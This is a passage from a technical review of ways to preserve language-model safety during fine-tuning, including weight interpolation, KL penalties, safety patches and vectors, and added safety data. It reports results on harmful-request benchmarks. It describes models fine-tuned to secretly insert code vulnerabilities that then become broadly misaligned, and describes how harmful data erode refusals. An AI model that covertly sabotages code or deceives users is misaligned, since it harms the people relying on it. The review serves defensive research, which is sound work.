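A trainer can also keep a direction-wise penalty and update its directions during training. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of a safety score to find the directions in which safety is currently changing fastest. It measures the cosine between the leading part of this gradient at one training step and the same part k steps later. The directions stayed similar for several steps and then gradually changed, so the method recomputes them at the longest interval for which the cosine stays above a chosen threshold.

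Between measurements, they shrink only harmful movement. If a task update has a component a along a safety direction, and a positive a improves safety, they leave it alone. If a is negative, they replace it with

a/(1 + sw²),

where w is the direction's weight in the safety gradient and s is the strength of the penalty. The factor 1/(1 + sw²) has the same form as shrinkage under a Gaussian prior, but a Gaussian centred on θ_A would shrink the helpful movement just as much.

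Qi, Wang and colleagues also add small steps that raise the safety score directly. The resulting models had ASRs up to 35.5 percentage points lower than those of the models they started from. The starting models therefore can't have been at a peak of safety, although the quadratic theory assumes that θ_A is at one. For these models, a prior centred on θ_A would pull the weights back toward a model that was less safe than one a few small steps away.

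## Experiments that interpolate aligned and fine-tuned weights

Researchers first used weight interpolation to keep image classifiers accurate on unfamiliar pictures, and later to preserve safety in language models. In both settings it often undoes much of the damage from fine-tuning, but the amount rarely matches the λ² law. It is unclear from the published comparisons whether interpolation works better than an explicit prior centred on θ_A.

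### Interpolation in image classifiers

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced the method in 2021 under the name WiSE-FT. CLIP can classify photographs without fine-tuning, given only the names of the categories. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ordinary pictures but lowered it on unusual ones. Changing the learning rate could shift accuracy on unusual pictures by as much as 8 points while shifting ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3. Wortsman and colleagues tried averaging the weights because earlier work had found that this can succeed when two networks share part of their training, and because it adds no computation when the model runs.

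Halfway interpolation scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on six further tests, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. It scored at most 0.3 points lower on the kind of data used for fine-tuning.

They also published accuracy at intervals of 0.05 in λ, which lets us check the λ² law. The table shows results for a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The last column gives values from a quadratic curve through the measurements at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, so its other three values are predictions.

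| λ | Measured accuracy | λ² law | Quadratic with a linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.5 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.7 |
| 0.75 | 73.9 | 70.9 | 73.9 |
| 0.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| 1 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

The law fails, but the quadratic approximation behind it does well. The law assumes that the starting model already performs as well as it can on the old skill. CLIP did not do so on these images, so moving its weights a short way toward the fine-tuned weights improved it, and moving them further made it worse.

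The best λ also depended on the amount of data. When Wortsman and colleagues retrained only the last layer, a small λ worked best with one picture per category and a larger λ worked best with more, as the Stein factor predicts. They recommend λ = 0.5 when nothing else is known. In their main tests, its average accuracy was at most 0.4 points below that of the best λ.

They compared interpolation with two kinds of prior. The first was the L2-SP penalty on distance from the starting weights. No penalty strength, learning rate or training length matched the best results from interpolation. L2-SP and early stopping both shrink weight changes most in flat directions, so in theory they should do worse than interpolation when the old skill and the new task depend on the same directions in the same proportions. This condition plausibly holds here, because the unusual pictures show the same categories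 of object as ImageNet. Refusing harmful requests has much less in common with summarising contracts, so L2-SP could still preserve safety better than interpolation does.

In the second comparison, which involved only the last layer, CLIP was trained on a mixture of the true labels and its own original predictions. Weighting the original predictions by 1 − λ is equivalent to adding a KL penalty on the user's own prompts with β = (1 − λ)/λ. This penalty should match interpolation when the change is small. Interpolation did as well or better, and it needs only one training run to try every λ.

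### Four harmless tasks

To apply the method to safety, Farn and colleagues (2025, revised version) fine-tuned three aligned models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. For each of the first three tasks, they took 10,000 examples and set aside a tenth for validation. They trained LoRA corrections of rank 8 with three random seeds, and mostly used the weights after 500 steps (200 for tool use) because these performed better than later weights. At eight examples per step, 500 steps cover less than half of the training data. They then tried every λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that scored best on the task's validation data.

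They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HEx-PHI (330 requests, collected by Qi and colleagues). The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from an earlier version of the paper. Each cell lists results for the aligned, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order. The last column gives the share of the ASR increase from fine-tuning that remained after merging.

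| Task | Task score | AdvBench ASR (%) | HEx-PHI ASR (%) | Added ASR kept (AdvBench, HEx-PHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61, 0.68, 0.69 | 0, 4.25, 0.64 | 1.22, 14.80, 6.38 | 15%, 38% |
| Medical | 0.52, 0.57, 0.57 | 0, 30.06, 0.32 | 1.22, 38.85, 4.06 | 1%, 8% |
| Code | 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 | 0, 2.25, 0.71 | 1.22, 11.67, 4.27 | 32%, 29% |
| Tool use | 0.93, 0.96, 0.96 | 0, 0.83, 0.77 | 1.22, 3.45, 2.44 | 93%, 55% |

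Merging worked best on the medical task, where it removed almost all the damage to safety. In the revised version of the paper, the medical task score also rose slightly, from 0.5711 to 0.5738. Merging worked less well for reasoning. The revised version reports a HEx-PHI ASR of 12.41 percent for the fine-tuned reasoning model, instead of 14.80 percent. By that figure, 46 percent of the increase in ASR from fine-tuning remained after merging.

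Merging helped even less in some cases. Qwen's HEx-PHI ASR on the medical task was 9.09 percent before fine-tuning, 12.42 percent after it and 11.11 percent after merging, so about 61 percent of the added harm remained. The improvement amounts to about 13 answers out of 990, from 330 requests over three seeds. The 93 percent for tool use means little because there were only 13 harmful answers before merging and 12 after it, out of 1,560. Merging can't repair much when fine-tuning has done little damage, and its benefit is then hard to measure.

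### Comparing the results with the λ² law

Farn and colleagues do not list the λ they selected for each model using validation, so their results do not allow a direct test of the law. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the best λ for the medical task at around 0.5 to 0.6. At those values, the law predicts that 25 to 36 percent of the damage remains, but the merged Llama model kept 1 percent on AdvBench and 8 percent on HEx-PHI.

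The law can also be checked without λ. Both safety tests used the same merged models, so the law predicts that the same share of the damage will remain on both. The two shares are close for code, at 32 and 29 percent, but not for reasoning, at 15 and 38 percent.

Refusal margins explain these differences better. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave no harmful answers on AdvBench but a few on HEx-PHI, so its margins on HEx-PHI were probably smaller, and smaller margins make requests flip at a lower λ. Margins can also explain the medical result. At λ = 0.6, a request returns to refusal if its margin after fine-tuning is below zero by less than two thirds of its original size. Medical training may have pushed many requests just past the threshold, where moving the weights partway back to the aligned model is enough to restore refusal. Measuring the margins in the two endpoint models would test this,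 but Farn and colleagues report only ASR.

In one case, merging made the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. In the earlier version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a HEx-PHI ASR of 5.85 percent before medical training, 9.79 percent after it and 1.92 percent after merging. On AdvBench, the corresponding rates were 2.70, 4.16 and 0.32 percent. CLIP's accuracy on paintings and sculptures was also higher after merging than before fine-tuning. A prior centred on θ_A penalises every move away from the aligned model, so it would not predict this improvement.

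The task scores also depart from the law. It predicts that any λ below 1 loses some of the gain, but merging matched or slightly improved the score on all four tasks. The law describes the training loss, however, and on new examples a smaller λ also removes noise, as the Stein factor does.

Because the task score is so flat, small errors in a validation score can decide between two values of λ that have almost the same task performance but very different safety. Choosing λ by task validation preserved the medical model's safety well, but a provider can't count on that for the next dataset.

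Farn and colleagues also tried other ways of merging on the medical task:

- SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It left a HEx-PHI ASR of 24.27 percent, compared with 4.06 percent for plain averaging.
- DARE deletes random parts of the fine-tuning update and enlarges the rest. It left 23.41 percent.
- Model Stock averages the models from the three seeds, then sets λ from the geometry of the weights. It left only 2.13 percent but lowered the task score from 0.57 to 0.55.

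They found that ASR rose more slowly with λ under plain averaging than under SLERP or DARE. The difference from SLERP is odd, because a small LoRA correction barely changes the direction of the weights, so SLERP's arc should almost coincide with the straight line that plain averaging follows. The difference seems more likely to come from how the software applied the two methods than from the geometry. Model Stock was less reliable on code, where it lost the whole task gain but kept 55 percent of the added HEx-PHI ASR.

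### Merging against weight decay

In the revised paper, Farn and colleagues also compare merging with two standard regularisers, dropout and weight decay, and conclude that merging often restores more safety. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training and has no particular connection to θ_A. Weight decay is more relevant because they used LoRA. In ordinary fine-tuning it pulls the weights toward zero, but in LoRA it shrinks the factors B and A, which pulls the model toward θ_A, where the correction BA is zero.

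The pull was far too weak to matter. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of at most 0.5. At each step, the AdamW optimiser multiplies the weights by one minus the product of these two numbers:

1 − 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.99995

After 500 steps the combined factor is about 0.975, so decay shrank B and A by at most about 2.5 percent each, and their product by about 5 percent. Interpolation at λ = 0.95 has roughly the same effect, and under the λ² law it would remove only a tenth of the safety damage. Halving BA through decay alone would require a coefficient of about 7, or more if the task gradient opposed the decay.

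Even strong decay on the two factors would differ from L2-SP. For a given correction BA, the smallest possible value of ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) is the sum of the singular values of BA, whereas L2-SP penalises the sum of their squares. A penalty on the factors therefore favours corrections that use few directions, while L2-SP mainly discourages large moves in any one direction.

So the experiment shows that merging beats very weak regularisation. A fair test of a prior centred on θ_A would add (τ/2)‖BA‖² for each layer to the training loss, and vary τ from a value with no visible effect to one that nearly freezes the model. It would then compare the ASR of penalised and interpolated models with equal task scores. If each method instead used the setting with the best task validation score, the comparison would mostly measure how close each setting happened to keep the model to θ_A.

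Two additions would make the test more informative. Training with a KL penalty on the user's own prompts, with β = (1 − λ)/λ, would check whether interpolation behaves like the prior it corresponds to in theory. Training with a Fisher-weighted penalty would show how much it helps to know the safety directions. Researchers should run all of these both for 500 steps and close to convergence, because interpolation after a short run already resembles L2-SP. They should also record refusal margins, since two models that both refuse can have similar ASR but very different margins.

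### Moving averages during training

A trainer can also average while training is under way. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, kept an exponential moving average of the weights alongside ordinary training. If the average m starts at θ_A and ρ is a number slightly below 1, each step updates it by

m_t = ρ m_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) θ_t

After T steps, θ_A makes up a share ρᵀ of the average, and the training checkpoints make up the rest, with the latest counting most. In the path averaging that reproduces L2-SP, the earliest checkpoints count most instead.

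The share of θ_A in the moving average falls quickly as training continues. With ρ = 0.999, it is 61 percent after 500 steps but less than 1 percent after 5,000. A moving average with a fixed ρ therefore protects less in longer runs, unlike interpolation with a fixed λ. Wortsman and colleagues removed the starting weights from a moving average and rescaled the remainder. They showed that interpolating between the starting weights and this corrected average, with λ = 1 − ρᵀ, gives exactly the original moving average. In their image experiments, changing ρ produced the same trade-off as changing λ.

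In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) treat the influence of old weights as a defect because it makes the average lag behind ordinary training, and they propose a correction that removes the lag. This makes sense for a trainer who cares only about the new task, but the lag also helps protect safety by keeping the model closer to θ_A.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. The attack success rate was 16 percent after standard training. It fell to about 5 percent when they chose the learning rate, batch size and similar settings more carefully, and to about 3 percent with the moving average. They counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, a test that can misclassify both safe and unsafe replies. Most of the improvement came from the training settings, so an experiment that starts from badly chosen settings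 may overstate the benefit of averaging.

In the quadratic theory, a lower learning rate gives no protection if training runs proportionally longer. Kim, Kwak and colleagues extended training at low learning rates and still found lower ASR at similar task scores. One likely reason is that large, noisy steps move the weights away from the smooth path toward the minimum. The researchers suggest that such steps push the model out of its safety basin.

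They also found that a dataset's size does little to predict how dangerous it is. Training on 50,000 examples from Alpaca led to an ASR of 18.46 percent, while training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, led to an ASR of 0.19 percent. A rule that sets λ from n alone would therefore be wrong for at least one of these datasets.

### Safety patches

Interpolation moves the fine-tuned weights back along the path that fine-tuning took. A safety patch moves them in a direction that improves refusals, whatever the user's data were. The Fisher-weighted prior helps to explain why this can work better. Rearranging its estimate so that it starts from θ_T gives

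θ_T − (nH + cF)⁻¹ cF d

If the safety loss is quadratic, Fd is its gradient at θ_T. The ideal correction in this model is therefore the safety gradient, adjusted for how much each direction matters to the task. A small step against the safety gradient omits this adjustment but still does not change the weights in directions that do not affect safety. Interpolation subtracts (1 − λ)d, which removes part of the new skill in every direction.

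Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, patched models by training them for ten passes on a single refusal, chosen from a pool of 256. In one test, they patched a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had been fine-tuned on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.7 percent to 0, while the score on the database task fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. General refusals worked better than specific ones. When they patched a damaged Llama 2 model with a refusal about one specific kind of harm, ASR ended between 0.6 and 16.4 percent, depending on the kind. With three refusals that were more general, it was at most 0.3 percent.

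Zhang, He and colleagues attribute this to the safety gradient having only a few important directions. In Llama 3.1, the top 20 directions accounted for 92 percent of the gradient's squared size. Part of this concentration is automatic, because the gradient of a weight matrix on one example can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. The similarity between the subspaces spanned by gradients from different refusals is better evidence for their explanation.

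They also added the leading safety directions, scaled by a varying coefficient, to a Llama 2 model damaged by fine-tuning on database queries and 100 harmful examples. ASR stayed fairly high at small coefficients, then dropped sharply to near zero beyond about 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task performance fell. The sharp drop would be expected from refusal margins if many requests flip to refusal at nearly the same coefficient, and it is hard to reconcile with any smooth law for ASR.

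The upper limit distinguishes patching from interpolation. If margins change linearly along the path, an interpolated model refuses a harmless request only if at least one of the two endpoint models would. A patch can push the model beyond both endpoints. In Zhang, He and colleagues' experiments, for example, a Mistral model trained on harmful examples and then patched had an ASR of 16.4 percent, lower than the original aligned model's 23.6 percent.

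This makes the patch new evidence rather than a prior, and its effect does not fit the simple two-hypothesis model of belief. Under that model, offsetting 1,000 harmful examples should take a comparable amount of opposing evidence, but one refusal, repeated for ten passes, was enough. Fine-tuning evidently does not weight all evidence equally, and the latest examples may count for much more.

### Safety vectors

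A safety vector is a correction that a provider computes once and adds to many models. Wu, Li and colleagues (*ENCHTABLE*, 2025) computed one by training an aligned model on harmful answers and subtracting the resulting weights from the original weights. They then scaled the vector to a tenth of the size of the change between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, and reduced it further in layers where it overlapped with the task. As with a fixed λ, the correction grows with the fine-tuning change.

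They compared it with several other repairs on three specialised versions of Llama 3. RESTA adds a safety vector without their adjustments. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) says that SafeLoRA uses the weight difference between the aligned model and an unaligned one as the safe subspace, then projects an update onto that subspace if the two differ too much. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over four sets of harmful questions. The aligned Llama model scored 3.0 percent.

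| Method | Code model | Maths model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.2 | 47.1 | 8.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 4.8 | 57.6 | 4.8 |
| RESTA | 2.0 | 4.2 | 23.3 |
| Model Stock | 5.4 | 59.9 | 3.8 |
| EnchTable | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

All the repairs made the code model much safer, but three of them made another model less safe than leaving it unrepaired. SafeLoRA failed worst on maths, where it also cut the average task score from 0.597 to 0.030. The maths model had trained on 10 million instruction–answer pairs, so it had probably moved much further from the aligned model than it would have in a short LoRA run. The theory predicts that a strong pull toward the aligned weights reduces task performance most when fine-tuning has moved the weights far, but it doesn't predict that the pull would make the model less safe. When the two sets of weights are far apart, a model interpolated between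 them may no longer behave like a blend of the two.

RESTA's failure on the medical model shows that a fixed safety vector doesn't suit every task either. Wu, Li and colleagues avoided this failure, and one variant of their method cut the medical model's unsafe rate to 0.2 percent with no loss of medical accuracy. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* adapts the correction by measuring curvature. It reports that the shape of the loss on harmful content survives fine-tuning, and uses second-order information to raise that loss while preserving task performance. This resembles restoring the factor (nH + cF)⁻¹, which a simple patch omits. The reported survival of the loss's shape seems to conflict with the elevenfold change in safety curvature that Guo and colleagues measured, although they looked at refusals instead of harmful answers.

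### Why harmless data are the easy case

Farn and colleagues trained only on harmless data and list this as a limitation. Their results are little evidence of what interpolation would do after training on harmful answers, because such training can lower refusal margins much further.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered a request's margin from +6 to −2, and the halfway average still refused it 88 percent of the time. If harmful training lowers the same margin to −12, the margin changes sign at λ = 0.33 instead of 0.75, and the halfway average refuses only about 5 percent of the time. A λ that protects one customer's model can therefore fail on another's.

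Choosing λ by task validation would make the problem worse. When the training answers are harmful, the validation answers are too, so a model scores better the more it complies, and validation favours a λ close to 1. The directions that matter to the task are then largely the same as those that matter to safety, and a Fisher-weighted prior can't separate them either. Some separation is possible with a mixed dataset, such as database queries plus 100 harmful examples, as the one-example patch shows. To choose λ for interpolation, a provider would first need to measure the fine-tuned model's margins on harmful requests.

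## Experiments that hold the model near its aligned state during training

A penalty applied during training has to be set in advance, whereas a provider who averages weights can try different values of λ after the customer's job has finished. But the provider can choose what the penalty preserves, such as the weights, the outputs on certain prompts or the words that begin a refusal. In one direct comparison, a KL penalty and a small amount of added safe data each removed more than 90% of the broad misbehaviour caused by harmful fine-tuning. The KL penalty also stopped the model from learning a harmless but unusual task, while the added data did not.

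### Emergent misalignment as a test

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This setup is a useful test of a safety prior because the training data contain no examples of the broad misbehaviour. An ideal prior would let the model learn the narrow task without changing the rest of its behaviour.

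Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a fine-tuning provider could use. They trained LoRA corrections on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version with four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. GPT-4o-mini then graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also used held-out questions from the training domain to check whether the model had learned the harmful task itself.

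They tested these defences, among others:

- A KL penalty with β = 0.1, computed on the user's own training data.
- A feature-distance penalty on the squared change in the model's internal activations at every fifth layer.
- Added safety data, equal to 5 percent of the training set (270 examples). These were ordinary answers to harmless requests, chosen at random or by a selection rule.
- An inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that it was an evil, malicious assistant.

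Two harmless tasks tested how much holding the model near its aligned state impairs learning. In the first, arithmetic operators swap meanings, so that + means multiply and × means add. The second is answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives results for the 7B model in percent. The first three columns use the security data, and the last two come from separate runs on the harmless tasks.

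| Defence | General questions, misaligned | General questions, incoherent | Security questions, misaligned | Swapped operators, correct | Faroese, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None | 26.25 | 19.38 | 16.83 | 30.00 | 41.60 |
| KL penalty | 2.04 | 1.79 | 6.57 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| Feature distance | 24.42 | 20.12 | 17.70 | 29.40 | 39.45 |
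| Random safety data | 1.38 | 26.05 | 17.23 | 28.52 | 40.90 |
| Selected safety data | 1.26 | 14.94 | 18.23 | 36.14 | 40.30 |
| Inoculation prompt | 17.88 | 15.25 | 14.67 | 34.60 | 43.00 |

Nearly all of these scores come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It didn't hinder learning of the harmful task either, so it was probably too weak, like the weight decay that Farn and colleagues tested. The result is weak evidence about whether a stronger penalty would work.

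The inoculation prompt affects the prior over hypotheses, because obeying an instruction is weak evidence about how the assistant behaves by default. The prompt removed only about a third of the general misalignment in the 7B model, but it reduced the rate from 40.83 to 6.25 percent in the 32B model.

### How strong was the KL penalty?

In the quadratic theory, a KL penalty of β = 0.1 on the user's own prompts matches interpolation with λ = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That should keep 99 percent of the task gain but also 83 percent of the damage. In the experiment, the penalty removed 93 percent of the added general misalignment and all of the learning on swapped operators, and a pull this weak can't explain either result.

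The most likely explanation is the scale of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues write the training loss as cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence, but they don't state whether they sum the divergence over tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes) or average it. If they summed it over a 100-token answer but averaged the cross-entropy, a stated β of 0.1 would act like β = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.09.

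Their runs at other strengths allow a rough check. The table below uses the security data and counts only misalignment above the level before fine-tuning. The third column gives the λ at which the λ² law would leave the observed share of general misalignment. The fourth gives the share of narrow learning that should survive at that λ, 1 − (1 − λ)².

| Stated β | General misalignment left | λ that would explain it | Narrow learning predicted | Narrow learning observed |
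|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% | 0.86 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 52% | 0.72 | 92% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.27 | 47% | 31% |

These values of λ correspond to penalties 13 to 27 times stronger than the stated ones. Once λ is fitted to general misalignment, the theory predicts narrow learning fairly well, but this only weakly supports the theory. The law describes losses, whereas the experiments measured rates of answers that cross a threshold, and thresholds can make misalignment fall faster than the law predicts. The insecure-code data also fit the law badly. At β = 0.03, 12 percent of the general misalignment remained. The law predicts that the model would then keep 57 percent of the narrow learning, but it kept 97 percent.

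The direction of the divergence may also matter. With D_KL(p_A ‖ p_θ) and β = 0.1, a token that the training data always use should reach a probability of 0.91, however unlikely it was before. With the distributions reversed, the result depends on the starting probability, and a token that the aligned model gives a probability of one in a million should reach only about 0.69. The model would still get three such tokens in a row right about a third of the time, so direction alone can't explain a score of zero.

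A strong KL penalty explains the operator result well. The aligned model assigns almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so the penalty for answering 8 is very large. At λ = 0.27, the mixture of old and new answers would get each swapped operation right about 27 percent of the time, and three in a row about 2 percent. On ordinary arithmetic, where the old answers are correct, the model trained with the penalty scored 48.2 percent and the model trained without it scored 37.0 percent.

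The Faroese questions ask for a short span copied from the passage. The aligned model may already find the right span but lose credit by wrapping it in a sentence. Learning to give a shorter answer requires only a small change in the output probabilities. Five repeat runs without a defence averaged 40.68 percent with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the penalised model's 44.55 percent is probably a real improvement. The prediction that a strong prior fails on distant tasks therefore still holds if distance means how low a probability the aligned model gives the right answers, rather than how foreign the subject looks to a person.

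In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced accuracy more gradually as it was strengthened. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B model on maths problems with three random seeds. Accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty, but only to 87.7 percent at β = 0.1 and 78.3 percent at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it ended at 61.3 percent, below where it started.

With the medical data, a KL penalty at β = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 19.75 to 10.25 percent. The model still learned the harmful task as fully as it did without the penalty (52.5 percent against 51.7), so the penalty did more than slow training down. At β = 0.1, it reduced general misalignment further, but also reduced learning of the harmful task by about a third.

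### Safety examples as imaginary observations

Suppose a trainer adds m prompts to the user's n examples and lets the aligned model answer them. The expected loss on an added answer is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the aligned model to the new one on that prompt. For small weight changes, the m answers therefore add

(m/2)(θ − θ_A)ᵀF(θ − θ_A)

to the loss, where F is the Fisher information on the added prompts. This is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation with strength c = m, obtained without computing F. Like a KL penalty on safety prompts, it also stays up to date when the curvature changes.

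If F and the task curvature H have the same principal directions, the model keeps a fraction

h/(h + (m/n)f)

of the move along a direction with task curvature h and safety curvature f. At m/n = 0.05, it keeps 95 percent of the move where the two curvatures are equal and 50 percent where f is 20 times as large. A small amount of added data can therefore give strong protection only if broad misbehaviour lies in directions where f is much larger than h.

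This roughly explains why the added data had a better trade-off than the KL penalty. A KL penalty on the user's own prompts most strongly resists change in the directions that affect the task, while safety examples most strongly resist change in the directions that affect general behaviour. On the security data, both defences cut general misalignment to about 1 or 2 percent, but the model trained with selected safety data still learned the harmful task fully. In separate runs, the same defence also let the model learn the swapped operators.

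Kaczér and colleagues also tested the version in which the aligned model writes the added answers. General misalignment on the security data fell to 14.05 percent with 1 percent added data, 1.63 with 5 percent, 0.63 with 20 percent and 0.46 with 50 percent. If all the damage lay along one direction, f would be about 37, 62, 30 and 15 times h, respectively. A fixed quadratic prior would give the same ratio every time, so these numbers fit less well. The ratios are at least of the same order, which is about as much agreement as one can expect from single runs scored against a threshold.

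The standard version took its answers from an instruction dataset, WildGuardMix, so the implied prior was not centred exactly on θ_A. This may be why random safety data made the 7B model less coherent. When the aligned model wrote the answers instead, the share of incoherent replies fell from 26.1 to 16.7 percent in the 7B model and from 8.3 to 1.3 percent in the 32B model. General misalignment in the 32B model was almost the same with either set of answers.

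The selection rule favours candidate answers that several deliberately misaligned models predict badly relative to an aligned model. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. In the two-hypothesis model, these answers have a high likelihood ratio in favour of the aligned assistant, so each one is stronger evidence for it. The rule also picks many refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues filtered out because the refusals led to more incoherent answers.

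In the 7B model, selecting the safety data lowered general misalignment, averaged over the four datasets, from 2.2 percent with random data to 1.0 percent. The difference was smaller in the 32B model, which averaged 5.2 percent with random data and 4.5 percent with selected data, and random data did better on two of the four datasets. The KL penalty had a lower average than either in the 32B model, at 2.8 percent, but it again prevented much of the narrow learning. The larger model may need more safety data. With 50 percent added, selected data reduced its average misalignment to 0.3 percent.

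Another possible explanation for the good trade-off is that the model learned when to misbehave. Both the added examples and the test questions are ordinary requests from many domains. A model could therefore fit all of its training data and pass the test by giving bad advice about security and good answers to everything else. Passing would not guarantee good answers to requests that resemble neither kind of training data.

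The cue that separates the two kinds of data could also be superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. After they equalised the lengths, further training could again push the models into misalignment and back out. Repeating the added-data experiment with matched lengths would show how much of the protection comes from the content of the safe answers.

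### Why distance alone can favour broad misalignment

A penalty on distance from θ_A works against safety if the generally misaligned model lies closer to θ_A than a model that has learned only the narrow task. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and that the general solution is also more stable.

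Two sets of weights could fit the harmful data equally well, with one misbehaving everywhere at distance 1 from θ_A and the other misbehaving only on the training topic at distance 1.5. Under the equal-strength prior, the penalty is τ/2 for the first and 2.25 × τ/2 for the second. Since both fit the data equally well, the prior tips the balance towards broad misalignment. Increasing τ limits how far the weights move but strengthens this preference. A prior shaped by F can reverse it, because the Fisher-weighted penalty depends on how much the answers to ordinary prompts change, and the broad solution changes those answers.

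Interpolation can't correct the choice either. If fine-tuning has reached the broad solution, averaging scales down the broad change and the narrow skill together.

Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to be enough to find the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned, and found only small differences, which shrank with more test answers. In most of their experiments, across several models and datasets, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Comparisons between defences should therefore account for how much each model has learned, since anything that slows learning will tend to reduce misalignment.

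The KL penalty also protects the model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found misalignment spreading again after minimal training without the penalty. This is expected, because dropping the penalty discards the prior, and the same harmful data can then move the model freely. A provider who relies on a KL penalty must apply it to every later training job on the same model, and can't do so once a customer has the weights.

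### Protecting the first few tokens

Refusals usually start with a stock phrase, and what follows depends heavily on how the reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, therefore put the strongest constraint on the first five tokens. For the token y_t at position t of a training answer, the loss is

(2/β_t) log(1 + exp(β_t Δ_t)), with Δ_t = log p_A(y_t) − log p_θ(y_t)

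and all the probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the gradient from each token by 2/(1 + exp(−β_t Δ_t)). The factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree. Once the new model gives a token ten times its old probability, the factor falls to 0.02 if β_t = 2, but only to 0.89 if β_t = 0.1.

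The constraint limits how much each token can contribute to the training signal. Unlike a Gaussian prior, it never pulls a probability back toward its old value. Starting from θ_A, learning a token can reduce the loss by at most (2/β_t) log 2, which is 0.7 nats for tokens two to five and 13.9 for later ones. In the two-hypothesis model, this limits the evidence that the opening words of a harmful answer can provide.

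The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.5 percent and maths accuracy was 25.5 percent.

| Constraint | ASR after 100 harmful examples (%) | ASR after dialogue summaries (%) | Maths accuracy after maths training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 23.4 | 41.7 |
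| None, with warm-up | 89.4 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Strong on first five tokens, no warm-up | 29.1 | 23.1 | 37.2 |
| Strong on first five tokens, with warm-up | 4.6 | 3.2 | 37.4 |
| Weak everywhere (β_t = 0.1), with warm-up | 86.2 | 3.9 | 39.4 |
| Strong everywhere (β_t = 2), with warm-up | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

It matters which tokens are constrained most strongly. In the two runs that constrained all tokens equally, the weak constraint failed to protect the model against harmful data, and the strong one stopped it from learning maths. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens kept most of the safety and lowered maths accuracy by about 4 points.

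On harmless summaries, however, warm-up alone accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The constraint has no effect at θ_A, where its gradient equals that of ordinary training, so a few large early steps can do the damage before the constraint starts to act. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that ASR on the summaries reached 22.1 percent after ten steps, compared with about 25 percent at the end of training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues likewise found that better training settings prevented most of the damage from harmless data.

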